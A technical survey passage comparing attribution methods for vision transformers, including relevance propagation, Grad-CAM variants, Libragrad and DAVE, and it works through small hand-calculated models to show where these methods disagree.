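LRP's most obvious advantage is that it takes less computation than perturbation methods. Buratti and colleagues measured 67 billion operations for one AttnLRP map of ViT-Base, about a seventieth of what ViT-CX needed and a two-thousandth of what RISE needed. Removing tokens one by one takes a pass for each token, while LRP needs one backward pass however many there are, so the gap grows with the number of patches. LRP uses more memory, though, because it has to keep or recompute the activations of every layer.

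LRP also avoids the problems of altering images, such as missingness bias and having to choose a replacement value. However, the user has to choose propagation rules, and switching between the ε-rule and the γ-rule changed CP-LRP's score on ViT-B/16 more than twofold.

The values in a conserved map add up to the class logit, which makes them easier to interpret than those in most saliency maps. They are in units of the logit and keep evidence against the class separate from evidence for it. Of the methods above, the 2020 and 2021 attention methods, PA-LRP's final maps and GradSkip all break conservation at some stage and so lose this benefit. Adding up the relevance and comparing it with the logit reveals this failure, which the Pointing Game misses, and takes no extra pass through the network.

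The same backward pass also assigns relevance to every unit inside the network, whereas a masking method would need a separate experiment for each unit. Achtibat and colleagues applied this to Phi-1.5, a language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". They used AttnLRP to find one neuron that responds to text about cold and another linked to sweets. When they switched off the first and strongly amplified the second, the model placed the bears in a candy store. Relevance had narrowed the search from many thousands of neurons to two, and the intervention confirmed that these affected the output.

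## Grad-CAM and input gradients on vision transformers

Relevance propagation needs a rule for each kind of operation in the network, whereas gradient methods mostly rely on derivatives that deep learning software already computes for training. The best known gradient method, Grad-CAM, takes the gradient of the class score at one layer and uses it to combine that layer's feature maps into a coarse map of the image. Other gradient methods take the gradient with respect to the input pixels.

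### Grad-CAM on a convolutional network

Grad-CAM weights each feature map *A*<sup>k</sup> of a convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here *y*<sup>c</sup> is the logit of class *c* and *Z* is the number of locations. Suppose one feature map responds to orange scales and another to leaves, with average gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 for "goldfish". A location where their activations are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. A location where they are 0 and 3 gets −1.5, which the ReLU sets to 0.

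Computing a Grad-CAM map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. In *Grad-CAM*, the maps for a photograph of a dog and a cat highlight the animal that matches the chosen class. They look very similar to occlusion maps, which took far more computation.

In convolutional networks that average each final feature map over the image and then apply a linear layer, the gradient is the same at every location, so averaging it loses no information. The Grad-CAM map's values before the ReLU add up to the logit, apart from the bias, and setting the features at one location to zero would lower the logit by exactly that location's value. But covering the pixels at that location could have a different effect, because each feature depends on a wide area of the image. In other networks, the layers after *A* are not linear, and the weights describe them only for very small changes in *A*.

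### Patch tokens in place of feature maps

On ViT-B/16, the grid of patch tokens can be treated as 768 feature maps, as in ViT-CX. But only the final [CLS] token feeds the output, so the final patch tokens receive no gradient and Grad-CAM produces a blank map from them. Cheng (2025) contrasts this with convolutional networks, where global pooling makes the output depend on every final location.

The user therefore has to choose an earlier layer, such as the normalisation just before the last attention step, where patch tokens still influence [CLS] through their keys and values. Swin averages its final tokens instead of using [CLS], so Grad-CAM works on it much as it does on a convolutional network.

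The best layer for Grad-CAM has to be found by trial and error. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) got their best Grad-CAM results on ViT-B/16 from layer 8 of 12. They also found that including the gradient at [CLS] in the average helped slightly.

Averaging the gradients can also hide differences in how much each patch contributes. Suppose [CLS] gives 0.9 of its attention to a fish token and 0.1 to a gravel token, and both have an activation of 2 in a channel that raises the goldfish logit. If the attention stays fixed and the channel has a weight of 1, the fish contributes 1.8 and the gravel 0.2. The gradients are 0.9 and 0.1, but Grad-CAM replaces both with their average of 0.5, so each patch gets a value of 1. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each location's activation by its own gradient, would give 1.8 and 0.2. *TextCAM* (2025) also notes that Grad-CAM's channel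 weights can be less stable on some transformers because of token mixing.

A Grad-CAM map therefore shows activations weighted by the score's local sensitivity to each channel. The calculation doesn't test how the score would change if a region were removed, which is why Score-CAM replaces the gradient with a masking test. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) also warn that sensitivity is not necessarily causal contribution in their review of 57 papers, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*. On a transformer, each value also belongs to a token, and by layer 8 a gravel token may contain information about the fish.

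### Attention-guided CAM and LeGrad

Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, use attention scores as the feature maps. For each head *h* in each block *b*, they take the scores *s* between [CLS] and the patches, apply a sigmoid σ, and multiply by the positive part of the gradient *g* of the logit with respect to the attention weights:

$$L = \sum_b \sum_h \sigma(s_{b,h}) \odot \text{ReLU}(g_{b,h})$$

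The gradient travels down the residual connections of [CLS], so the method leaves out influence that reaches [CLS] through other patches. The method replaces the softmax with a sigmoid because the softmax can let a single background patch dominate the map. For the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, the sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, where the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sigmoid values are flatter than the attention the network used for its prediction.

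Leem and Seo drew a box around the area where the map exceeded half its maximum and compared it with the labelled box using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap divided by the total area the two boxes cover. On ImageNet, attention-guided CAM scored 0.521, rollout 0.360, and Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method 0.203. The 2020 method was more precise than attention-guided CAM (0.91 against 0.83) but covered only 22% of the object's box, compared with 63%. In a pixel-removal test the gap was much smaller, 0.369 to 0.340, so the advantage of attention-guided CAM lies mostly in covering more of the object.

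Plain Grad-CAM had an IoU of just 0.065 in this comparison, whereas Xie and colleagues found it second only to ViT-CX in the Pointing Game on DeiT-B. The two studies used different tests and networks, and they might also have applied Grad-CAM to different layers, so a poor Grad-CAM result on a transformer may partly reflect its settings.

LeGrad, the method of Bousselham and colleagues, uses the gradient itself as the map:

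1. After each block, average all the tokens and apply the output head to get a class score for that block.
2. Compute the gradient of this score with respect to the block's attention weights, and set negative values to zero.
3. For each patch, average the gradients over all heads and all tokens that could attend to it.
4. Average the results over the blocks.

A high value means that the score would rise if other tokens paid slightly more attention to the patch, even if they currently pay it very little. Using only gradients also makes it easier to combine layers. When Bousselham and colleagues combined Grad-CAM maps from all layers in the same way, the results barely improved. They attribute this to the different ranges of activations in each layer.

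LeGrad was tested on a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and compared with methods including TextSpan, which matches the network's internal features with text.

| Method | IoU, ImageNet objects | IoU, OpenImagesV7 | Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 58.7 | 48.4 | 13.97 |
| TextSpan | 40.3 | 9.4 | 14.26 |
| Gradient and attention (2021) | 47.5 | 5.9 | 17.70 |
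| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 8.7 | 22.86 |

LeGrad's IoU on OpenImagesV7 is five times TextSpan's, but the two methods perform almost equally when tested by removing pixels, so most of LeGrad's advantage is in locating objects. LeGrad also explains scores that the network never computes. Those scores come from an average of the tokens after each block, whereas the network classifies from [CLS] after the last block. Schaffer and colleagues' experiments with direct readouts of patch tokens showed how misleading such substitute scores can be.

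### Finer-CAM: comparison with a similar class

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, keep the Grad-CAM calculation but change the score it explains. They subtract part of the logit of a similar class *d*, which changes each feature map's weight to

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

Their main example compares two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, which differ mainly in wing colour. Suppose the feature map for a blue body has a weight of 0.8 for grosbeak and 0.7 for grandala, while the map for the wing pattern has 0.5 and −0.1. Ordinary Grad-CAM gives more weight to the body. With Zhang and colleagues' setting of γ = 0.6, the body's weight falls to 0.38 and the wing's rises to 0.56. The full method averages the weights over comparisons with the three most similar classes.

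Finer-CAM was tested on classifiers built on CLIP's image encoder. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the Deletion score hardly changed, from 0.079 to 0.076. The paper argues that Deletion is a poor test here because it ignores the similar class that the target is compared with. Its own measure subtracts the fall in the similar class's probability from the fall in the target's. With the top 5% of pixels removed, this difference rose from 0.174 to 0.192. The improvement is modest, and the measure closely matches what the method is designed to find. Finer-CAM is most useful for explaining why a network chose one species over another, which an ordinary Grad-CAM map doesn't show.

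### BiCAM: evidence for and against a class

Grad-CAM, attention-guided CAM and LeGrad all discard negative values. BiCAM, which Su and Luo introduced in March 2026, keeps them. It multiplies each patch's attention weight α by the effect of its value vector *v* on the class logit:

$$M_j = \sum_b \sum_h \alpha_{b,h,j}\,(v_{b,h,j} \cdot g_{b,h})$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the logit with respect to what [CLS] receives from attention. The sum covers the last two thirds of the blocks. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" has the opposite signs. Su and Luo caution that a negative value describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, not "strict counterfactual absence". The map therefore does not show that removing the zebra would raise the "tusker" score.

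On VOC, a dataset of scenes with labelled objects, BiCAM had an IoU of 0.370 and attention-guided CAM had 0.356. Their faithfulness scores, which measure the difference between the results of removing the least important patches first and removing the most important first, were 0.463 and 0.427. BiCAM also scored higher on both measures on COCO, a similar dataset.

The ImageNet comparison is less reliable. Su and Luo's scores for the other methods match Leem and Seo's to the fourth decimal place, so they probably come from that paper. Leem and Seo removed pixels, whereas Su and Luo removed whole patches. BiCAM also has a higher IoU on ImageNet (0.542 to 0.521) but lower pixel accuracy (0.625 to 0.734). Rescaling a signed map may contribute to this. If values run from −1 to 0.8, rescaling them to between 0 and 1 moves a patch with no effect from 0 to 0.56, which is above the threshold of 0.5,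 so the patch counts as part of the object.

BiCAM's localisation depends strongly on how much it softens the attention. It divides the attention scores by 2 before the softmax, which would change the weights in the earlier example to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Without this softening, IoU on VOC falls from 0.370 to 0.105. Dividing by 3 lowers IoU to 0.206 but raises faithfulness to 0.490, the highest of the three settings. Su and Luo's choice of 2 therefore favours agreement with object labels over faithfulness, and they chose it using one of their test datasets.

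They also use the ratio of positive to negative values to detect adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network. The test scored 0.80 on average, where guessing scores 0.5. However, it measures how much the ratio changes from the clean version of the same image, which a defender would not normally have.

### Four ways to use gradients at the pixels

The simplest input-gradient map shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives input × gradient, which in a linear network is the pixel's exact contribution. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image *x̄*, such as a black one, to the photograph *x*:

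$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x})\big)\,dt$$

These values add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̄*), and the path reduces the problem of saturated gradients. Integrated gradients runs the network on altered images, but it fades all the pixels together and never removes one region while keeping the rest. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the photograph. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) puts the usual noise level at 10–20% of the image's range of values.

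### Why the gradients look noisy

On vision transformers, input-gradient maps often look like speckle with a faint grid. The grid arises partly because every patch enters the network through the same embedding matrix. This makes the gradients of each patch's 768 colour values a mixture of the same learned patterns, so similar textures can recur every 16 pixels.

The speckle has another cause. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, point out that most transformer layers multiply their input by something that itself depends on the input, such as attention weights. For a single number, such a layer has the form *F*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)*x*, and its derivative has two parts:

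$$F'(x) = g(x) + g'(x)\,x$$

Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x* by *g*(*x*) = 0.5 + 0.01 sin(100*x*), which always stays between 0.49 and 0.51. Near *x* = 2, the second term of the layer's derivative, *x g*′(*x*) = *x* cos(100*x*), swings between about −2 and 2. A tiny ripple in *g* can therefore dominate the gradient while barely changing the output.

### Libragrad: gradients that account for the whole score

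Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, find a related fault by adding up the contributions. In a network made of linear layers and ReLUs, the inputs times their gradients, plus the biases times theirs, equal the output exactly. Multiplication and division break this rule:

| Function | Inputs | Output | Sum of input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 6, 2 | 8 | 8 |
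| *x*₁ × *x*₂ | 6, 2 | 12 | 24 |
| *x*₁ / *x*₂ | 6, 2 | 3 | 0 |

The product doubles the total, as it does under the standard LRP rule, and the quotient cancels the total. Layer normalisation also divides, so it causes the same cancellation seen in the extended AttnLRP maps.

Libragrad leaves the network's predictions unchanged and alters only the backward pass:

- In attention, it treats the attention weights as constants, so the gradient flows only through the values.
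- In layer normalisation, it treats the standard deviation as a constant.
- In activation functions such as GELU, which multiply a number by a gate between 0 and 1, it treats the gate as a constant.
- Where a layer multiplies two branches together, it halves the gradient of each.

In the division example, holding the denominator constant gives *x*₁ a contribution of ½ × 6 = 3, the full output. The treatment of attention and normalisation is the same as in CP-LRP, but here it can improve any method that uses gradients. FullGrad+, which sums activation × gradient over all layers and includes the biases, gave the best results. Scores are averages over seven large networks, and higher is better. The deletion score measures how much accuracy falls when the most important patches are removed first, and the segmentation score compares the maps with object outlines.

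| Method | Deletion | Deletion with Libragrad | Segmentation | Segmentation with Libragrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4 | n/a | 38.3 | n/a |
| Input × gradient | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| HiResCAM | 34.2 | 50.6 | 48.5 | 65.1 |
| Grad-CAM, layers combined | 39.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

Without the repair, input × gradient was barely better than chance at finding the object. Integrated gradients did little better, scoring 32.1 and 43.3. With 50 steps, its values also failed to add up to the total the theory requires, with an average error of 6.2. Mehri and colleagues prove that using a fixed number of steps can't rule out such errors. Repaired FullGrad had an error of 0.0.

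The paper describes the improvement as universal, but its tables contain exceptions. On DeiT3-H, the repair lowered Grad-CAM's segmentation score from 60.3 to 46.7. On the X-ray dataset MURA, it lowered the deletion score of input × gradient from 25.5 to 21.6. FullGrad+ improved on every network and dataset.

When the repairs were removed one at a time on another network, EVA2-S, the layer normalisation repair mattered most. Full Libragrad scored 71.7 on deletion. Without the normalisation repair it scored 49.9, close to the 48.0 of ordinary gradients. Without the attention repair it scored 65.2, and removing the activation repair made almost no difference.

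A correct total doesn't guarantee that each patch gets the right share. In tests by Izadi and colleagues, Libragrad's rank varied widely between networks.

### DAVE: averaging over small rotations and noise

DAVE starts with much the same repair. It keeps *g*(*x*) and drops *g*′(*x*)*x* in every layer, which in a plain vision transformer means holding attention weights, normalisation and gates constant. This gives every pixel a weight that describes how the network transformed this particular image. The grid remains, because the patch embedding is part of that transformation. DAVE then proceeds as follows:

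1. Rotate the image by a small random angle of up to 20 degrees and add a little noise.
2. Compute the pixel weights for this altered image.
3. Rotate the weights back to match the original image.
4. Repeat with 50 random versions, average the weights and multiply them by the original pixels.

Evidence on the fish rotates with the fish, so it lines up again after step 3 and remains after averaging. The patch grid stays fixed while the image rotates, so after step 3 the grid lies at a different angle each time and largely averages out. SmoothGrad averages ordinary gradients, including the unstable part that DAVE removes before averaging.

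Wróbel and colleagues measured localisation in two ways. Grid Pointing Game scores locate the peak of the map, and Energy Pointing Game scores give the share of the map's total value inside the object's box. These are percentages on ImageNet:

| Method | ViT-B Grid | ViT-B Energy | DeiT-III-B Grid | DeiT-III-B Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 32.7 | 55.3 | 30.0 | 67.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 56.0 | 31.5 | 68.1 |
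| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 58.5 | 31.7 | 68.1 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 80.1 | 34.6 | 77.5 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 60.8 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| Gradient and relevance (2020) | 55.0 | 80.8 | 52.3 | 81.9 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 78.6 | 65.8 | 82.4 |

DAVE scores far higher than the other pixel-gradient methods, and on DeiT-III-B it is clearly the best method on the Grid measure. On ViT-B its Grid lead is small, and the 2020 method does better on Energy. The comparison leaves out Libragrad, so it doesn't show how much the averaging adds to the shared repair. When the researchers removed the least important pixels first, DAVE preserved the class probability best on both networks.

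Removing the grid patterns makes a map cleaner but not necessarily more faithful. Wróbel and colleagues accept that the patterns contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because patterns that barely change from image to image help little in explaining an individual prediction. If a network did respond to where an edge fell within a patch, the averaging could hide that response.

### Speed, class specificity and localisation

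Gradient methods are fast. Bousselham and colleagues measured 108 maps per second for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 and 96 for LeGrad, compared with 21 for the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues and 4 for LRP. DAVE loses some of this speed because it needs 50 forward and backward passes.

The maps are also specific to a class, unlike those from attention rollout. The same calculation works for any differentiable output, such as a word in a caption or the match between an image and a text. With CLIP, a user can type "red epaulets" and get a map for that phrase. Zhang and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave only a weak response for this prompt, but that subtracting the score for "bird" located the red patches on the bird's wings.

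Grad-CAM often localises well. In the HiLRP tests, its maps partly agreed with Shapley values on two of the three networks, which suggests that the maps can also reflect the effects of interventions.

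## Small models worked by hand, where the methods disagree

When two methods produce different maps for ViT-B/16, the cause is hard to find because the network's computation is too complex for a person to follow. With a formula of two or three inputs, a reader can calculate each method's result by hand and see which step makes the results differ.

### A linear model, where most methods agree

In this example, an image has three patches, each described by a single number (*a*, *b* and *c*), and the class score is *f* = 2*a* + 2*b* − *c*. An image with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3 scores 4 + 2 − 3 = 3. Hiding a patch sets its value to 0.

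| Method | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one patch | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Inserting one patch into a blank image | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Relevance, basic rule | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| RISE, half the patches visible | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

In a linear model, a patch adds the same amount whichever other patches are visible, and the slope is the same everywhere, so it makes no difference whether a method removes patches, reveals them, averages over patch orders or follows a gradient. The plain gradient, however, gives the effect of one unit of input instead of the whole input. RISE adds a constant to every patch's value, here 1.5. Subtracting that constant and doubling the result gives 4, 2 and −3 again.

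The agreement depends on the replacement value. Replacing *a* with a grey patch of value 1 lowers the score by only 2, while gradient × input and the basic relevance rule still give 4.

### Two goldfish, either of which is enough

Now let *a* and *b* be two goldfish and *c* some gravel, each 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. The score is *f* = min(1, *a* + *b*), so one visible fish gives the full score of 1 and the gravel has no effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes this function to show that deleting one input at a time and taking gradients can both miss redundant evidence.

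With both fish visible, the methods give these answers:

- Deleting one fish leaves the score at 1, so each fish gets 0.
- Inserting one fish into a blank image raises the score from 0 to 1, so each fish gets 1.
- The Shapley value of each fish is 0.5, because a fish adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second.
- Integrated gradients brightens both fish together. The score climbs to 1 by half brightness and then stays flat, and each fish gets half of the rise, 0.5.
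- The plain gradient is 0, because the score is already on the flat part.
- RISE gives each fish 1, since every mask that shows it scores 1. The gravel gets 0.75, because three of the four combinations of fish score 1.

Deletion tests necessity and insertion tests sufficiency. The Shapley value here is the average of the two scores, which loses some information. Changing the function to *f* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), so that a positive output requires both fish, shows what is lost.

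| Method | Either fish is enough: each fish | Gravel | Both fish needed: each fish | Gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Insertion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same map for these two opposite situations. RISE also gives the same map for both once software rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Deletion and insertion together distinguish the two situations.

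ViT-CX's scores depend on its masks. If the embeddings put both fish in one mask and the gravel in another, ViT-CX scores each fish 1 and the gravel 0, whether the network needs one fish or both. If each patch has its own mask, the scores are the same when either fish is enough, but all three are 0 when the network needs both.

The two 0.5s follow from the axioms these methods satisfy, which require the values to add up to 1, the gravel to get 0 and the two interchangeable fish to get equal shares, whether the network needs one fish or both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients with a list of such axioms, including completeness, which is called efficiency for Shapley values. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that axioms of this kind tend to force similar attributions.

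Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree when symmetry does not determine the answer. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, because the smaller input determines the output all along the path. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. The researchers call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

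### The same function written as two networks

The result of relevance propagation for min(1, *a* + *b*) depends on both the formula and how the network computes it.

One possible network has a single unit that adds the inputs and caps the sum at 1. When both fish are visible, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. The AttnLRP rule for a function of a single value passes all the relevance through the cap, and the linear rule then gives each fish 0.5.

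The network in Shrikumar and colleagues' example computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*). With both fish visible, the hidden unit receives −1 and outputs 0, so the score is the constant 1. All the relevance is assigned to that constant, so each fish gets 0.

Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the original LRP rules amount to gradient × input, apart from scaling and adjustments for numerical stability. The two match for a ReLU because the ratio of its output to its input, either 0 or 1, is also its slope. For the capped unit, the ratio is ½ but the slope is 0, so relevance and gradient × input differ.

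DeepLIFT handles the ReLU version by comparing each unit's value with its value on a reference image. The hidden unit is 1 on a blank image and 0 when both fish are present. DeepLIFT splits that change equally, giving each fish 0.5. Like integrated gradients, it requires the user to choose a reference.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same explanation, a property they call implementation invariance. Gradients and integrated gradients have it, as does any method that only runs the network. LRP and DeepLIFT don't. Their counterexample is this pair of networks, which always agree:

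$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

For inputs of 3 and 1, both networks output 1. If LRP shares relevance among the inputs only, the first network gives 1.5 and −0.5, while the second gives 2 and −1. If constants keep their own share, as in Bach and colleagues' version, both networks give 3 and −1, with −1 left on the constant. Giving constants a share doesn't help with the capped unit, or with the product of three numbers that You and colleagues used, which contains no constants.

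The effect can be extreme for rules that favour positive contributions. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes how to rewrite a network, without changing its function, so that such a rule moves nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that cannot affect the output. A small example is *f* = *a* + 99*c* − 99*c*, where *a* is the fish, *c* is the gravel, and the last two terms are in separate hidden units. The gravel terms cancel. With *a* = *c* = 1, the basic rule gives the fish 1 and the gravel 99 − 99 = 0. A rule that follows only positive contributions gives the fish 0.01 and the gravel 0.99. The γ-rule with γ = 0.25, the setting HiLRP uses on most networks, gives 0.05 and 0.95, which is nearly the same result. Trained networks are unlikely to contain such matched pairs, but large terms that partly cancel occur along residual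 connections.

Researchers who develop LRP accept that it lacks implementation invariance. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) and *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) both recommend canonization, which means rewriting the network in a standard equivalent form before applying the rules. In convolutional networks, this usually means merging batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer. Transformers instead use layer normalisation, which cannot be merged in the same way because its divisor changes with every image. You et al. suggest canonizing whole attention blocks but leave this for future work. Someone would also have to choose the standard form, and that choice would determine whether the two fish get 0 or 0.5.

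Invariance alone doesn't make a method accurate. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both versions of You and colleagues' small attention network, but those maps had a correlation of −0.37 with the effects of deleting single pixels. For AttnLRP, that correlation was 0.07 on one version and −0.07 on the other.

### One attention head

Suppose an attention head gives a fish token a weight of 0.7 and a gravel token a weight of 0.3. Their values are 2 and −1, so the output is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1.

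With the attention weights held fixed, as in CP-LRP and HiLRP, the fish gets a relevance of 1.4 and the gravel gets −0.3. Dropping a token gives different numbers because the other token's weight rises. Without the fish, the gravel's weight rises from 0.3 to 1 and the output falls from 1.1 to −1, so the fish's effect is 2.1. Without the gravel, the output rises from 1.1 to 2, so the gravel's effect is −0.9.

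| Method | Fish | Gravel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, attention fixed | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Setting the token's value to zero, attention fixed | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Dropping the token | 2.1 | −0.9 | 1.2 |
| Keeping only that token | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, with an output of 0 when both are missing | 2.05 | −0.95 | 1.1 |

The second row shows that relevance with fixed attention here matches the effect of replacing the token with an empty one that still receives 70% of the attention, which is a different intervention from dropping the token.

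For a token with weight α<sub>j</sub> and value *v*<sub>j</sub> in a head with output *o*, the effect of dropping it is

$$o - o_{\text{without } j} = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(v_j - o)$$

whereas its relevance is α<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub>. Relevance compares the token's value with zero, while dropping compares it with the current output. The two can therefore have opposite signs. If the gravel's value were 1 instead of −1, the output would be 1.7 and the gravel's relevance would be 0.3. Dropping the gravel would raise the output to 2, so its effect would be −0.3. The gravel supports the class, but less strongly than the fish, and it dilutes the average.

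AttnLRP gives a third answer because it also sends relevance through the attention weights. If the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 come from scores of 0.85 and 0, the fish gets 0.7 through its value and 0.13 through its key, and the gravel gets −0.15. The attending token gets 0.13, and the softmax rule does not assign the remaining 0.28 to any token.

These calculations cover one head. In a full transformer, dropping a token also changes every later layer. Experiments on BERT by You and colleagues suggest that the treatment of attention still matters in a full model. Holding attention fixed brought relevance closer to the effects of single deletions mainly in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be more useful in earlier layers.

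### Why attention doesn't add up evidence

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single-layer transformer cannot represent an additive model, except in trivial cases. In an additive model, each token contributes its own amount to the score. The proof compares inputs that repeat one token. Attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' values, so the result is the same for two identical tokens as for ten, whereas an additive model would add the token's contribution once for each copy.

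The proof leaves out position vectors, though Leemann and colleagues report that language models with position vectors behave similarly. ViT-B/16 also has a [CLS] token, so its input never consists entirely of identical tokens. Extra copies can then change the output, but by less each time. If [CLS] has a value of 0, each fish token has a value of 1, and [CLS] attends equally to itself and to every fish token, the output is 0.50 with one fish, 0.67 with two and 0.75 with three. Attention can therefore make repeated evidence partly redundant even without a cap like the one in min(1, *a* + *b*).

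The result matters most for methods that drop tokens, because they change the number of tokens. On a full grid, a head that attends equally to all 196 patches computes an average, which is additive.

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two scores instead of one. Their model, SLALOM, gives each token a value, which measures what it contributes alone, and an importance, which measures how much weight it carries beside other tokens. For the head above, the values 2 and −1 and the attention scores 0.85 and 0 predict the output exactly with both tokens, with only the fish and with only the gravel. No single score per token can do that, because the separate outputs, 2 and −1, add up to 1, while the output with both tokens is 1.1. They tested SLALOM on language models, so how well the two scores describe a deep vision transformer is an open question.

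### Different removals and different neighbourhoods

*Explaining by Removing* classifies 26 methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the results. In the goldfish example, deletion, RISE and Shapley values all hide patches in the same way and record the same score, and differ only in how they summarise the results. In the attention example, zeroing a value and dropping a token differ in how they remove features.

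This framework doesn't cover gradients or relevance. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, bring in the gradient methods by treating an explanation as a linear model fitted to the network near one input. They show that eight methods fit this description and differ in which altered inputs they use, called the neighbourhood, and how they measure the error of the fit. Some of them look like this for the two fish when either is enough:

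| Method | Neighbourhood | Value for each fish |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Tiny changes to the image | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | The whole image faded by a random amount | 0.5 |
| KernelSHAP | Patches switched on and off, with Shapley weights | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | One patch switched off | 0 |

The gradient of 0 correctly describes how the score responds to tiny changes, and it fails only when someone uses it to predict the score after both fish are removed.

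Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as big as the best linear model's worst error over all inputs. With the fish switched on or off, the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The linear formula closest to all four is 0.25 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*, which is wrong by 0.25 every time. If the network is itself linear, the best linear model has no error, so the theorem doesn't limit how well an explanation can fit. The theorem also doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood matters, since the proof builds it around whichever input the explanation predicts worst.

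In their experiments on a small network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and the two methods that multiply gradients by inputs did best when the test replaced features with zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise. Deletion and Insertion hide whole patches, so they may likewise favour explanations that come from hiding patches.

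Grad-CAM and LRP fall outside Han and colleagues' framework. A fitted approximation depends only on the network's outputs, whereas LRP also depends on how the network computes them.

### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a stronger negative result about methods that satisfy both completeness and the linearity property of Shapley values, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. If the network could be any function from a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how it behaves.

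A single patch with brightness *a* shows how this can happen. The functions *f*(*a*) = *a* and *g*(*a*) = 3*a* − 2*a*² are both 0 when the patch is black and 1 at full brightness, so any complete method gives the patch a value of 1 in both cases. But darkening the patch from 1 to 0.9 lowers *f* to 0.90 and raises *g* to 1.08, so the value of 1 doesn't show whether slight darkening will lower or raise the output. Linearity extends the argument to scores that add up the effects of many patches.

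So for a vision transformer, a patch's positive Shapley value or integrated gradient is not, by itself, evidence that dimming the patch would lower the class score. The theorem doesn't cover single deletions or RISE, which are not complete, or LRP, whose values depend on more than the function. These methods can fail in other ways. For example, deletion gives a redundant fish the same score of 0 as the gravel. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the question first, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer it. In the example, one run at *a* = 0.9 is enough.

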